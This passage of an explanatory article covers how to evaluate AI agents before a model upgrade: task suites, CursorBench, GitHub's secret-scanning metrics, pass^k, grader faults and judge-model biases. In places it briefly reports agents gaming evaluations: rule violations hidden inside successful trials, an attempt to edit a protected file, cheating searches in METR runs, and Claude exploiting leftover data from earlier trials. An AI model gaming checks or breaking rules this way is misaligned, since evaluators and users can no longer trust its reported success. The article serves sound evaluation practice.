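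Even Meta's 132 tasks could not separate models with similar success rates. Jha and colleagues ran five models three times each and got average success rates from 42.9% to 58.2%. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored within about one percentage point of each other, less than the variation between runs. The researchers concluded that these three were better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but declined to rank the three against each other.

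LangChain's *How we build evals for Deep Agents* argues that every task shapes the product, because engineers adjust prompts and tool descriptions until the product passes it. Hundreds of poorly chosen tasks would therefore push the product towards behaviour that its users don't care about. When LangChain compares models, it leaves out tests that any model would pass. It also labels each task by the skill it tests, such as retrieval or tool use. Similar labels would let the shop see that an upgrade had improved refunds and made order lookups worse.

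The difficulty of the tasks determines which changes a suite can show. The regression set mainly reveals losses, and the capability set mainly reveals gains, but the capability set also needs tasks of varying difficulty. If all 50 of the shop's hard tasks were far beyond any current model, the old model and a much better new one would both score zero. Meta's researchers sorted their tasks by how many of the five models passed all three runs, counting a task as easy if all five did and hard if at most one did. The shop could sort its tasks the same way, using the two or three models it is considering.

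Makers of public benchmarks often discard the easiest tasks. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, removed tasks that all the latest models had solved in five out of five attempts. A product's maker should keep plenty of such tasks for its regression set.

Choosing hard tasks by looking at what the current model fails can make a new model look better when it isn't. Suppose the old model has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 tasks. If the shop runs each task once, the model will fail about 50. If the shop makes those 50 the capability set and records the old model's score as zero, a new model of the same ability will pass about 25 of them and appear to have improved. The shop can avoid this error by running the old model again on the chosen tasks and using the second result as the baseline. Tasks with unstable results are common. When Lu, Zeng and colleagues ran 12 combinations of model and harness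 three times on each of their 242 public tasks, the three results differed in 22.8% of cases.

### CursorBench as a worked case

Cursor has described its private suite, CursorBench, in more detail than most companies do. The tasks come from its own engineers' use of the product. A feature called Cursor Blame links committed code (code saved to a project's permanent history) to the request that led the agent to write it. Jain explains that the developer's request becomes the task's input and the committed code becomes the reference solution.

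Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) compares tasks in CursorBench with those in public benchmarks. The median CursorBench request is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 for the public benchmarks. The median reference solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and its multilingual version.

In one of the published examples, a developer complains that a program reports failure after three attempts even though the second and third succeeded. The developer points to a file and some logs, which contain unrelated warnings, and asks for a fix. The cause is a bug in esbuild, a tool that translates the code into an older form. The bug made an error from the first attempt persist through the later ones. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* mentions two more tasks. One consists of an error report and the word "fix". In the other, the user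 blames the wrong part of the program, and the agent has to notice.

Cursor uses AI agents, which Jain calls agentic graders, to grade the answers to such vague requests. The company runs each model in a copy of its real product and averages the results of several passes through the suite.

Jain reports that CursorBench shows larger gaps between leading models than public benchmarks do. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, the small model Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3% and GPT-5 scored 74.9%, although developers find such models clearly different. The technical report's scores for seven models from other companies allow a rough check of this claim.

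| Difference in percentage points | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Best model minus worst, of seven | 27.9 | 11.7 |
| Gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 9.8 | 2.0 |
| Gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 7.4 | 8.5 |

The overall spread is much wider on CursorBench. The evidence is mixed for a company considering an upgrade, because one of these two improvements barely showed up on the public benchmark, while the other showed up slightly more strongly there than on CursorBench.

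Agreement with live use is better evidence that a suite measures the right thing than a wide spread in scores, since models could differ widely on something that users never notice. Cursor tracks several indirect signs of whether the agent's work helped developers, and Jain reports that CursorBench rankings follow these more closely than public rankings do. The company also experiments on live traffic. It once removed a search tool from the agent and found that the tool mattered mainly for questions about large codebases. These live measures sometimes catch a change that the graders accept but developers dislike, so Cursor doesn't rely on the suite alone.

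This is probably the most important claim about CursorBench, and outsiders can't assess it. Cursor hasn't published the live measures or a figure for how well they agree with the suite. It also hasn't published the number of tasks, more than a few examples of them, or how often the graders are wrong. Cursor warns on its leaderboard that small differences may mean nothing, but doesn't say how small. The suite also seems likely to have the same gap as Meta's, because a request that the agent failed completely may never have led to committed code.

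Cursor has a commercial interest in the results too. Anthropic's article calls Cursor an unusually neutral judge because it offers every major company's models, but Cursor also sells its own. In the technical report, its Composer 2 ranked second of the ten models on CursorBench and fifth on SWE-bench Multilingual. Cursor trained Composer 2 inside its own harness on the kind of work its users do, so the higher rank may reflect a real advantage for those users. It could also come from choices in the suite that happen to favour the model, and the published results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

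That interest has since grown. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that SpaceX obtained the right in April 2026 to buy Cursor for $60 billion, and IDC (2026) reports that SpaceX now controls both Cursor and the Grok models. Cursor trained Grok 4.7 jointly with SpaceXAI and advertises the model's score on a later version of CursorBench. Epoch AI also lists CursorBench scores, but it copies them from Cursor's leaderboard, so they aren't an independent check.

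### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Cursor said in its March 2026 technical report that using its own engineers' sessions completely avoided the risk of a model having trained on the tasks. A few months later, it disclosed that an earlier copy of its codebase had accidentally been included in the training data for Grok 4.5. Cursor's code contained the solutions to many of the tasks, so a model could learn them even if the tasks themselves never leaked. Cursor says this gives the model an advantage on CursorBench, but the size of the effect is unclear. The company left the suite out of the model's launch results and removed the data for future models.

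Ordinary testing also exposes tasks. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, compare AI tests with the SAT, the American university entrance exam, whose questions a student is unlikely to memorise and pass on. A company that tests a hosted model has to send it every question in full, and the provider may log them. If those logs later become training data for the next model, it will have been trained on the test. To avoid this problem, Scale AI, which runs private leaderboards, excludes models that may already have been exposed to its questions. The shop can't do that, because it has to give the same tasks to each new model from the same provider.

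The risk is smaller for the shop than for a famous benchmark. The shop's provider already receives thousands of real conversations of the same kind, and a test request doesn't include the grader or the expected result. But if the shop uses a judge model hosted by the same provider, it also sends the marking instructions and perhaps the reference solution. Code that checks the database on the shop's own machines reveals nothing to the provider.

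Truong and colleagues also draw on economic theory, in which hiding parts of a scoring system can discourage people from gaming it. They acknowledge that this result depends on the assumptions, and that openness can be better when people respond by actually improving. The shop's own engineers are trying to do well on its 200 unpublished tasks, though no AI company is. Each time a task fails, the engineers may add a line to the prompt that fixes only that case.

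The usual protection is to hold some tasks back. Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, gives entrants a running score while they work but decides the final ranking on a hidden set. The shop could let its engineers use 140 of the 200 tasks and reserve the other 60, which nobody consults when changing the prompt. If the agent then passes 95% of the first group and 80% of the second, and the two groups were similar to start with, much of the apparent progress was specific to the 140 tasks. This matters at an upgrade because the engineers wrote those extra lines in response to the old model's mistakes, so comparing the two models on the 140 tasks favors the old one.

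The main drawback of secrecy is that nobody outside can check the results. To reduce this problem, Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private but publishing its design. The content is the questions, answers and scoring rules. The design is an account of what the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. The SAT works roughly like this, with secret questions but published studies of how well scores predict university grades.

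The lack of outside checks isn't a serious problem for a company choosing a model for its own product, because its staff can read the transcripts and look up any task they doubt. It becomes a serious problem when the company quotes its scores to other people. Meta can't release its tasks because they contain proprietary code, but it has published the instructions for its automatic filters and the procedure it used to check them. Cursor has published where its tasks come from and what kinds of work they cover. By Truong and colleagues' standard, Cursor still needs to provide evidence that a higher CursorBench score means a more useful agent, and it could publish figures on this without revealing any tasks.

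## Metrics and automatic checks for one product

After writing its 200 tasks, the invented shop still has to decide what counts as a better agent. It wants the agent to resolve more requests, answer faster, cost less and never refund the wrong person, but a new model may improve some of these and worsen others.

GitHub faced a choice of this kind with secret scanning, a service that searches code for passwords and access keys that developers have left in by mistake. Many harmless strings look like credentials, so the service raises false alerts that waste developers' time. GitHub wanted to use a language model to check each suspicious string in context and drop the alerts that didn't matter.

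### How GitHub turned a decision into a metric

GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* (2026) starts from the company's need to decide whether the system could cut false alerts and still be safe for security work. Two standard measures address this question. Precision, the share of alerts that concern real credentials, shows how common false alerts are. Recall, the share of real credentials that produce an alert, matters for safety because a missed credential may let an attacker in, while a false alert wastes a few minutes.

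GitHub therefore aimed to reduce false alerts and treated recall as a constraint. A version could advance only if any drop in recall stayed within a range fixed beforehand. It also had to stay within limits on latency (response time), cost and reliability. Among the versions that qualified, GitHub chose the one that removed the most false alerts.

A single weighted score would have hidden the trade-off. Suppose a scanner flags 1,000 strings, 100 of them real credentials and 900 harmless, and a team tries two versions of a filter.

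| Invented secret scanner | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts removed, of 900 | 810 (90%) | 630 (70%) |
| Real credentials still reported, of 100 | 85 (85%) | 99 (99%) |
| Average of the two percentages | 87.5 | 84.5 |

Version A has the better average, but it hides 15 real credentials, while version B hides one. The team could count recall three times as heavily, which puts B ahead by 91.75 to 86.25. But then a third version that removed every false alert and hid ten real credentials would score 92.5 and beat both. Under any set of weights, removing enough false alerts can make up for hiding a real credential. A rule that recall must be at least 98% rejects every version except B. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and with only 100 real credentials in the test set, a single miss can decide whether a version passes, so a team that relies on such a rule needs to test with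 many real credentials.

GitHub also had to work out which alerts were false. Developers may dismiss a correct alert because they have already replaced the password, they accept the risk, or the alert is blocking their work. If 30 out of 100 dismissed alerts concerned real credentials, treating all 100 as false would count 30 errors against a model that correctly flagged those 30, and a better model could look worse. GitHub advises having people check the labels on important or ambiguous cases.

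An earlier round of this work shows why the constraint needs its own data. GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* (2026) reports that the system removed 75.76% of false alerts, against a target of 65%. The test used only alerts that customers had confirmed to be false, so a filter that suppressed every alert would have scored 100%. GitHub says detection stayed strong but gives no figure.

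In the later evaluation, the system removed 95% of the false positives in the offline dataset (stored examples, not live traffic) and kept recall within the permitted range. GitHub doesn't publish the range, the recall figure or the size of the dataset, so outsiders can't tell how much safety the company gave up, if any. The company considered the result good enough to begin experiments with live traffic, but not proof of how the system would behave there.

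By October 2026 GitHub had replaced its language-model pipeline with a much smaller model trained only to detect secrets. *GitHub’s model for secret detection* (Ozturkler and Fu, 2026) reports that the median scan time fell by 86%. *GitHub adopts cheaper AI model to catch secrets developers leave in code* (Pogorelec, 2026) adds that the cost of running the model fell by more than 98%. It also reports that the extra speed let GitHub check for these less recognisable secrets before accepting a developer's changes, whereas previously it could only raise an alert afterwards. A team that tracked only accuracy might not have looked for a smaller model.

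The shop can set up its own decision the same way. Its aim is to resolve more requests without a human colleague, and its constraints are that the agent never issues a refund without an identity check and takes at most twenty seconds per reply. The shop can trade the model's cost against success, however, because failures also cost it money. Suppose a conversation costs €0.04 on the old model and €0.12 on the new one, and each failure costs €5 of staff time. If the old model fails 10% of the time and the new one 5%, the full cost per conversation falls from €0.54 to €0.37, even though the bill for the model triples.

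### Checks written as code

Anthropic recommends grading with code wherever possible, because code is fast, cheap and easy to debug, and gives the same result every time. For most of the shop's tasks, the code reads the test database, as in the kettle task. WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, also checks the site's own records for an order, because a confirmation page can appear even when no order exists.

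The usual check for a programming product is a set of unit tests, short programs that each check one behaviour of a piece of code. SWE-bench Verified runs tests that failed before the agent's fix and should now pass, and tests that passed before it and should still pass. The second group detects fixes that break other features.

Format checks confirm that other software can read the output, for example that a refund request contains a numeric amount. This kind of check would have caught the formatting marks that stopped programs written by GPT-4 from running in 2023.

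Code can also check which tools the agent used. Mullen and Gunderman (2026), in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, describe a test from their work at Google in which an agent must answer a question about the weather in Mountain View, California, and fails unless it calls the web search tool. An agent that guessed "sunny" would often be right, so checking only the answer would pass many guesses. Mullen and Gunderman value small tests like this because they show which behaviour changed. When the total score on a large benchmark moves by a few points, engineers often have no idea why.

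### Grading the result or the path

Anthropic finds it too rigid to check that an agent followed a fixed list of steps in order, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers didn't expect. Suppose the shop's grader requires the agent to look up the order, check the customer's identity, read the refund policy and issue the refund, in that order. If a new model reads the policy first, it fails every refund task even though every customer gets the right refund. This is most likely to happen after an upgrade, because the engineers wrote the required steps while watching the old model. Mullen and Gunderman likewise reserve strict checks for simple tasks with one obvious right action.

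Even a check on the result can be too narrow. On τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that gave the passenger a better outcome than the test's designers had planned. The grader marked the trial as a failure, but Anthropic considers the agent's solution better. An airline might disagree, and a shop whose agent finds loopholes in its refund policy would probably want the trial to fail.

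The main objection to grading only the result is that an agent can reach it by breaking the rules. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer service in regulated industries, includes tasks in which a bank customer disputes a payment. One grader checks that the agent filed a dispute about the right transaction. This check doesn't show whether the agent first gave the customer the required disclosures, so the benchmark grades the process separately.

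Estimates of how often this matters vary widely. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examined successful trials on retail and airline tasks and found violations in about 27% of GPT-5's successes and up to 78% of a Mistral model's. Its broad definition of a violation includes failing to answer all of the customer's questions, which is poor service but not necessarily a broken rule. *NFTBench* (2026), which tests agents that trade digital collectibles, found far fewer cases. In 63 of 3,195 recorded trials (2%), a grader that looked at the final state accepted a result that a grader with access to the full record rejected, but 43 of the 63 involved forbidden approvals, which give another account permission to move the owner's assets.

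*NFTBench* also altered records on purpose to see what each grader would miss. In 254 of them, the agent granted a permission and later withdrew it, leaving a period in which an attacker could have used it. A grader that compared the state before and after the trial missed 239 of these because the permission was gone by the end.

A team can grade the result and add checks only for steps that are themselves requirements. The shop's agent may read the policy at any point, but it must check identity before it issues a refund. It also helps to report the verdicts separately. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) gives a score of 0 or 1 for whether the agent reached the goal, whether it kept to the rules and whether the record contains enough evidence of success, then multiplies the three scores. In one of its examples, an agent's code passes all the tests, but the agent had earlier tried to change a protected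 file, so it gets 1 for the goal, 0 for the rules and 0 overall. Separate scores would help the shop distinguish a model that can't work out the right refund from one that gets it right but skips the identity check. The second problem is easy to fix, because the harness can block the refund tool until the check is done.

### Partial credit

A pass-or-fail grade treats all failures alike, even though some are much closer to success than others. Anthropic gives the example of a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund. That agent is better than one that fails immediately.

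The shop could split the kettle task into finding the order, checking identity, issuing the refund and explaining it correctly, and give a quarter of a point for each. Partial credit is particularly useful on the capability set. Suppose the old and new models each complete 9 of the 50 hard tasks, but the old one earns 30% of the available points and the new one earns 70%. The new model gets much further before it fails. If most of its failures come at the same step, fixing one tool may turn many of them into passes.

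But a customer who receives three-quarters of the service still has no refund, so the shop shouldn't base a release on partial credit alone. Partial credit can also have the same problem as weighted scores, since an agent that issued the refund without checking identity would earn 0.75. The shop can prevent this by giving zero for any trial that breaks the identity rule and partial credit for the rest.

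### One success in several attempts, or success every time

A team that runs several trials of each task also has to choose how to combine the results. Two measures are common. If *p* is the chance that a single trial succeeds, and the trials are independent, then:

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, the chance that at least one of *k* trials succeeds
- pass^k = *p*ᵏ, the chance that all *k* trials succeed

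With one trial, pass@k and pass^k are equal. With three trials and a 75% chance of success in each, pass@3 is 98% and pass^3 is 42%.

Pass@k suits products that can discard bad attempts, such as a programming agent that writes five fixes and keeps one that passes the tests. Pass^k is a better fit for customer support, because each customer gets one attempt. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that an airline risks legal liability and damage to its reputation if its agent grants one passenger a refund and denies it to another in the same circumstances.

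A small gain in the average success rate can make a large difference to consistency, just as it does for a job with many steps. Suppose eight customers write in about cracked kettles. If the agent handles each request correctly 90% of the time, the chance that it handles all eight correctly is 0.90⁸, or 43%. At 95%, the chance rises to 0.95⁸, or 66%.

That calculation works for a single kind of request, but it can be badly misleading when applied to a suite's average. Suppose the shop's agent always passes 180 of its 200 tasks and always fails the other 20. The average and pass^8 are both 90%. An upgrade that fixes ten of the failing tasks raises both to 95%, with no extra gain in consistency.

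Real results lie between these extremes. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an early result from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that introduced pass^k in 2024, in which GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts at retail tasks and passed all eight attempts on 25% of the tasks. If every task had been equally hard, it would have passed all eight on only about 2%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a similar mixture for an agent running GPT-5. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

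Trials may not be independent, according to *ReliabilityBench* (2026). If a test server runs short of memory, several trials can fail together for a reason unrelated to the model.

Teams therefore calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results. *WRIT* (2026) gives the usual formula. If *c* of *n* trials succeeded, pass^k is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from all *n*. If the kettle task passes in nine trials out of ten, there are 45 pairs of trials and both succeed in 36 of them, so pass^2 is 80%. The formula needs at least *k* trials per task, so measuring pass^8 requires at least eight runs of every task. For the shop, that is at least 1,600 conversations per model.

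The choice of measure can change which model looks best. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested a range of models on 507 business tasks, running each task 20 times. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once, more than any other model, but only 17.60% every time. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success (58.31%) and second on the share of tasks solved all 20 times (46.89%). Its failures were evidently concentrated in tasks that it often or always failed. A support team would probably prefer Astra, but a team that can reliably pick out good answers from several attempts might do better with Kimi-K3.

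### When the grader or the harness is at fault

A metric is only as reliable as the grading behind it. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code and data. In late 2025, the CORE-Bench team reported a score of 42% for Claude Opus 4.5. Within about a week, the same model's score was 95%.

*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025), the makers' account, attributes most of the difference to the harness. The makers had used their own, CORE-Agent, but Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, found that the model did far better in Claude Code. Changing the harness alone raised the score to 78%. The makers then regraded eight answers as correct and removed one task that was impossible because its dataset was no longer online, which raised the score to 95%.

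Some of the grading errors came from the way the makers allowed for variation between runs. They had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within the range those runs predicted. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the range had no width, so the grader counted tiny rounding differences as mistakes. In one case it rejected 96.12 because the expected value was 96.124991…. Other errors occurred because a task description had more than one reasonable reading and the grader accepted only one.

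The harness had an even larger effect on the comparison between models. The leaderboard's page for *Claude Code* lists the older Opus 4.1's score in that harness, which the makers' account omits.

| CORE-Bench score before regrading | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| In CORE-Agent | 51% | 42% |
| In Claude Code | 42% | 78% |

The upgrade would have made a product built on CORE-Agent worse, but its team would have been wrong to conclude that the new model was less capable. The makers don't know why the two harnesses differ so much, but they suggest that the newer models may be better tuned to Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

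The weaker setup also cost more. Running the benchmark cost $169 in CORE-Agent and $87 in Claude Code, according to the leaderboard's page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. CORE-Agent also solved fewer tasks, so its cost per solved task was about 3.6 times as high. These figures ignore providers' discounts for repeated text, as *CORE-Bench Hard* notes, so the real gap may be different.

METR found a different kind of fault in the tasks it uses to measure how long a job AI agents can complete. According to Anthropic, several tasks told the agent to reach a certain score, but the grader required it to exceed that score. Models that followed the instructions therefore failed and did worse than models that ignored the stated target. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a general overhaul that removed 15 of the 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, generally because the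 descriptions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could earn points without doing the work.

Faults like these can go unnoticed for a long time. When CORE-Bench was built, the best agents scored about 20%, and a few overly strict graders hardly affected the results. The errors became obvious only when a model was good enough to solve the tasks in ways nobody had planned for. The shop should expect the same problem when it upgrades its model, because a better model is likely to produce more correct answers that the old graders weren't designed for.

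The most useful check is to read the transcripts of failed trials, starting with tasks that the new model fails every time. For each failure, GitHub asks whether the cause was the model, the prompt, the input, the surrounding software, the dataset or the label. In some of GitHub's failures, the model plausibly explained the wrong string because a nearby string looked more like a password. This suggested that the problem was how GitHub presented the string, and that a stronger model might not be needed.

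Successful trials need reading as well. The original τ-bench counted some empty responses as successes. METR uses language models and keywords to search its runs for signs of cheating, and several people review the flagged runs. It also checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish. The runs should take about a day, but with repairs and reviews the process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

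The shop can find other faults without running a model. It can give its graders the same correct answer as "€40", "40.00 EUR" and "forty euros", and all three should pass. It can also run each reference solution several times in a row. If the second run fails, the test database probably still holds the refund from the first, so the check for exactly one refund finds two. Leftover data can also help a model. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the project history from earlier trials.

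After repairing a grader, the team has to regrade both the old and new models' transcripts. Opus 4.5's 95% on CORE-Bench reflects manual checks of its answers, so comparing it with another model's uncorrected score would unfairly favor Opus 4.5. Regrading stored transcripts costs little, but if the repair changed the task itself, the old model has to attempt it again.

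## Grading by people and by judge models

Suppose the invented shop's new model handles the cracked kettle case and passes every check in code, but the agent asks for a photo the customer has already attached, takes nine messages for a job that needs four, and hints that she dropped the kettle herself. Code could count the messages, but it would be hard to write code that detects that the photo request was pointless or that the hint was insulting.

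Programming agents have similar faults. Anthropic first tested Claude Code for narrow qualities such as concise replies, and later for over-engineering, where the agent builds more than the user asked for. Over-engineered code can pass every unit test. Descript wants its video-editing agent to avoid breaking things, do what the user asked and do it well. Whether the agent did it well is mostly a matter of judgement.

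People who know the work are the best graders of these qualities, but they are slow. If a support manager needs three minutes per conversation, grading 200 trials from each of two models takes 20 hours. A judge model can do it in minutes, but its grades are useful only if they match the manager's. Descript started with human graders and then moved to judge models. Its product team writes the criteria, and people check the grades from time to time.

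### From reading transcripts to a rubric

Two or three of the shop's experienced support staff might start by reading 50 transcripts and noting in their own words what is wrong with each. They then group the notes, and if eleven of them amount to "asked for something it already had", that fault becomes a line in the *rubric*, a written list of criteria that a grader applies one by one. The staff use the rubric to label a fresh set of transcripts, which becomes the reference sample. Finally, the judge model grades the same transcripts, and the shop compares the model's grades with the staff's labels.

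"The agent didn't ask for anything the customer had already provided" is a much better criterion than "The reply was helpful", which two managers can read differently. Anthropic's sample rubric for a refund includes whether the agent explained the resolution clearly and whether its reply was grounded in what the policy tool returned. The judge needs to see the tool's result as well as the reply to apply that last criterion. Anthropic recommends using a separate judge for each quality and letting it answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, so that it doesn't make up a verdict.

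Shopify's *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems* warns against simply asking a model to rate each conversation from 0 to 10. Such a score is hard to check because nobody has defined the difference between a 6 and a 7.

Even a careful rubric usually changes once graders see the outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners build graders for a program that extracts named entities, such as companies, from tweets. Two of them required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, and at first they failed any output that broke this rule. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to pass those where most entities were proper nouns. Several participants realised they needed to change earlier grades, and one gave a bad grade to an output that didn't seem bad, just to stay consistent.

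Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out their criteria partly by grading, so the researchers conclude that nobody can settle the criteria completely in advance. Their study covered only nine people in sessions of about an hour, so it can't show how far criteria move when a team grades its own product for months. But an upgrade seems very likely to cause the same drift, because the new model will have faults and strengths that nobody has seen before.

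If the shop's staff add the criterion "doesn't blame the customer without evidence" after reading the new model's replies, they have to regrade the old model's transcripts too, as they would after repairing a grader. Otherwise, the new model looks worse for a fault that the old one may share. Shuffling the two models' transcripts together also helps, because a grader who gets stricter during the afternoon will then be stricter with both.

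### How closely experts agree

Before testing a judge model against people, the shop needs to know whether the people agree with each other. The raw percentage can mislead. Suppose two managers each pass 90 of 100 replies and give the same verdict on 84. If each had passed 90% of the replies at random, they would still have agreed on about 82, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

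kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11, so the managers hardly agree on which replies are bad. If each had passed half the replies, the same 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.68.

Low kappa is usually caused by an unclear criterion. The managers may disagree about whether a one-line apology is enough, and no judge model can match both of them until they agree.

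Shopify has at least three product experts label real conversations with Sidekick, its assistant for merchants. The experts' agreement with each other reached a kappa of 0.69. The first judge model's agreement with the experts was only 0.02, but it rose to 0.61 after Shopify rewrote the prompt several times. Shopify also randomly replaces the judge with a person to test whether anyone can spot the difference.

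This is a good result, though Shopify doesn't say how many conversations it rests on. Rewriting a prompt until it matches a set of labels can also fit it to the quirks of that set, so the final figure should come from conversations that nobody used while rewriting. Shopify also treats agreement between people as the most a judge can achieve, but a judge can match the majority vote of three experts more often than any two of them match each other, because the vote cancels some of their individual mistakes.

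### Side-by-side comparison

Another way to grade is to show someone two replies to the same request, one from each model, and ask which is better. The comparison should be blind, so the grader doesn't know which model wrote which reply, and the replies should be randomly placed on the left or right. A manager who would pass both replies may still clearly prefer one, so this method can pick up small differences in tone. It can't show whether either reply is good enough, since a grader may prefer one of two replies that are both rude.

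Judge models can make these comparisons too, but the order of the replies affects many of their verdicts. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four judges compare 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders, without allowing ties. Swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for the most stable judge and 53% for the least stable.

Judge models differ in which position they favour and how strongly. In *BayesJudge* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed almost no position preference on a set of summaries, while Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured whichever summary came second. Changing the judge may therefore also change the bias in a company's evaluation results.

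Suppose, for example, that the two models are equally good and the shop always puts the old model's reply first. If the judge picks the second reply in 40% of pairs purely because of its position, and splits the other 60% evenly, the new model wins 70% of the comparisons.

The order of the options can sway even capable judges. *Tampered ML* (2026) gave models a research design and a copy with a planted flaw, and examined cases where a model chose the sound design in one order but not in the other. When Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in these cases, it identified the flaw in its explanation 92% of the time. The model was evidently able to find the flaw, but still preferred the flawed design when the order was swapped.

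The standard remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and count a reversal as a tie. This doubles the number of judge calls but loses little information. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compared four judges with a set of reference answers and found that verdicts were right only 47–51% of the time, about chance, on pairs where the judge reversed itself, and 60–69% of the time on the other pairs. Running both orders therefore removes the least reliable verdicts, but many of the remaining ones are still wrong.

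### Judges that favour their own answers

A judge model may also favour its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without being told which model had written each one. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did, and all eight judges showed this bias. Revealing the names made the bias slightly smaller.

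Because the comparison holds the answer fixed, a model doesn't look biased just for writing good answers. But the comparison is only between judges, not between judges and doctors, so it can't show which judge was right.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using criteria that code can verify. They counted how often a judge marked a criterion as met when the answer had failed it. On programming problems, GPT-5 made this mistake about 20 times as often when judging its own programs as when judging those of unrelated models. It was still the most accurate judge in the study, with 97% of its verdicts correct.

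On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, the bias shifted some models' scores by up to 10 points. It affected criteria about communication more than those about accuracy, so it is a particular concern when grading tone. But Llama 4 Maverick graded its own HealthBench answers more harshly than other models' answers. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, checked whether judges were lenient towards their own model family and found no strong pattern.

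How much this bias matters for an upgrade depends on which providers made the models. If the shop moves between two models from the same provider, a judge from that provider will probably favour both, and much of the bias should cancel out. If the shop moves from an OpenAI model to an Anthropic one and uses an Anthropic judge, the full bias favours the new model.

A judge from a third company avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, and a panel of judges from several companies can also help. When Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five judges from different families, self-preference fell but didn't disappear. They also found that self-preference was much stronger when judges compared answers side by side than when they graded each answer against a rubric. It was slightly worse when judges graded one criterion at a time than when they graded all the criteria together, which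 is a small drawback of Anthropic's advice to use separate judges.

### When the judge is upgraded

The judge is a language model too, so its provider will eventually retire it. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) tested what happens when the newest version replaces the old one and the prompt stays the same. Their judges graded from 0 to 3 how relevant a passage is to a search query, and the researchers compared these with human grades. They tried a short direct prompt and a rubric that breaks each query into several questions.

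| Share of grades exactly matching people's (2019 data) | Direct prompt | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini → GPT-5 Mini | 55.8% → 35.6% | 39.0% → 45.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B → Qwen 3 8B | 58.1% → 42.8% | 47.9% → 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 → 3.5 Flash Lite | 46.8% → 54.1% | 52.1% → 52.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 → 3.8 Flash | 45.0% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 52.3% |

Upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini made grading much worse with one prompt and better with the other. Averages also hid changes in individual grades. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was clearly better than 3.1 with the direct prompt, yet 5.7% of passages went from a correct grade to a wrong one. A common fault in the newer Gemini Flash models was fixing on a single keyword or applying the criteria too strictly. Under the rubric, some newer judges reasoned correctly and then gave a score that contradicted their reasoning.

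Judging search results is different from judging support conversations, so the sizes of these changes may not carry over. But Yu and colleagues' advice to check the judge against people again after every update still applies. If the shop replaced its judge in the same week as its agent's model, either change could have caused a fall from 75% to 68%. The shop should first run the new judge on the reference sample, then use it to regrade stored transcripts from both product models.

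### Correcting a judge's score

Even a good judge makes mistakes, and they don't simply cancel out. The shop can measure them by comparing the judge's verdicts on the reference sample with the experts' labels. This gives the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of good replies it passes, and its *specificity*, the share of bad replies it fails.

The judge's pass rate then has two parts, the good replies that it rightly passes and the bad ones that it wrongly passes:

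observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for judge models.

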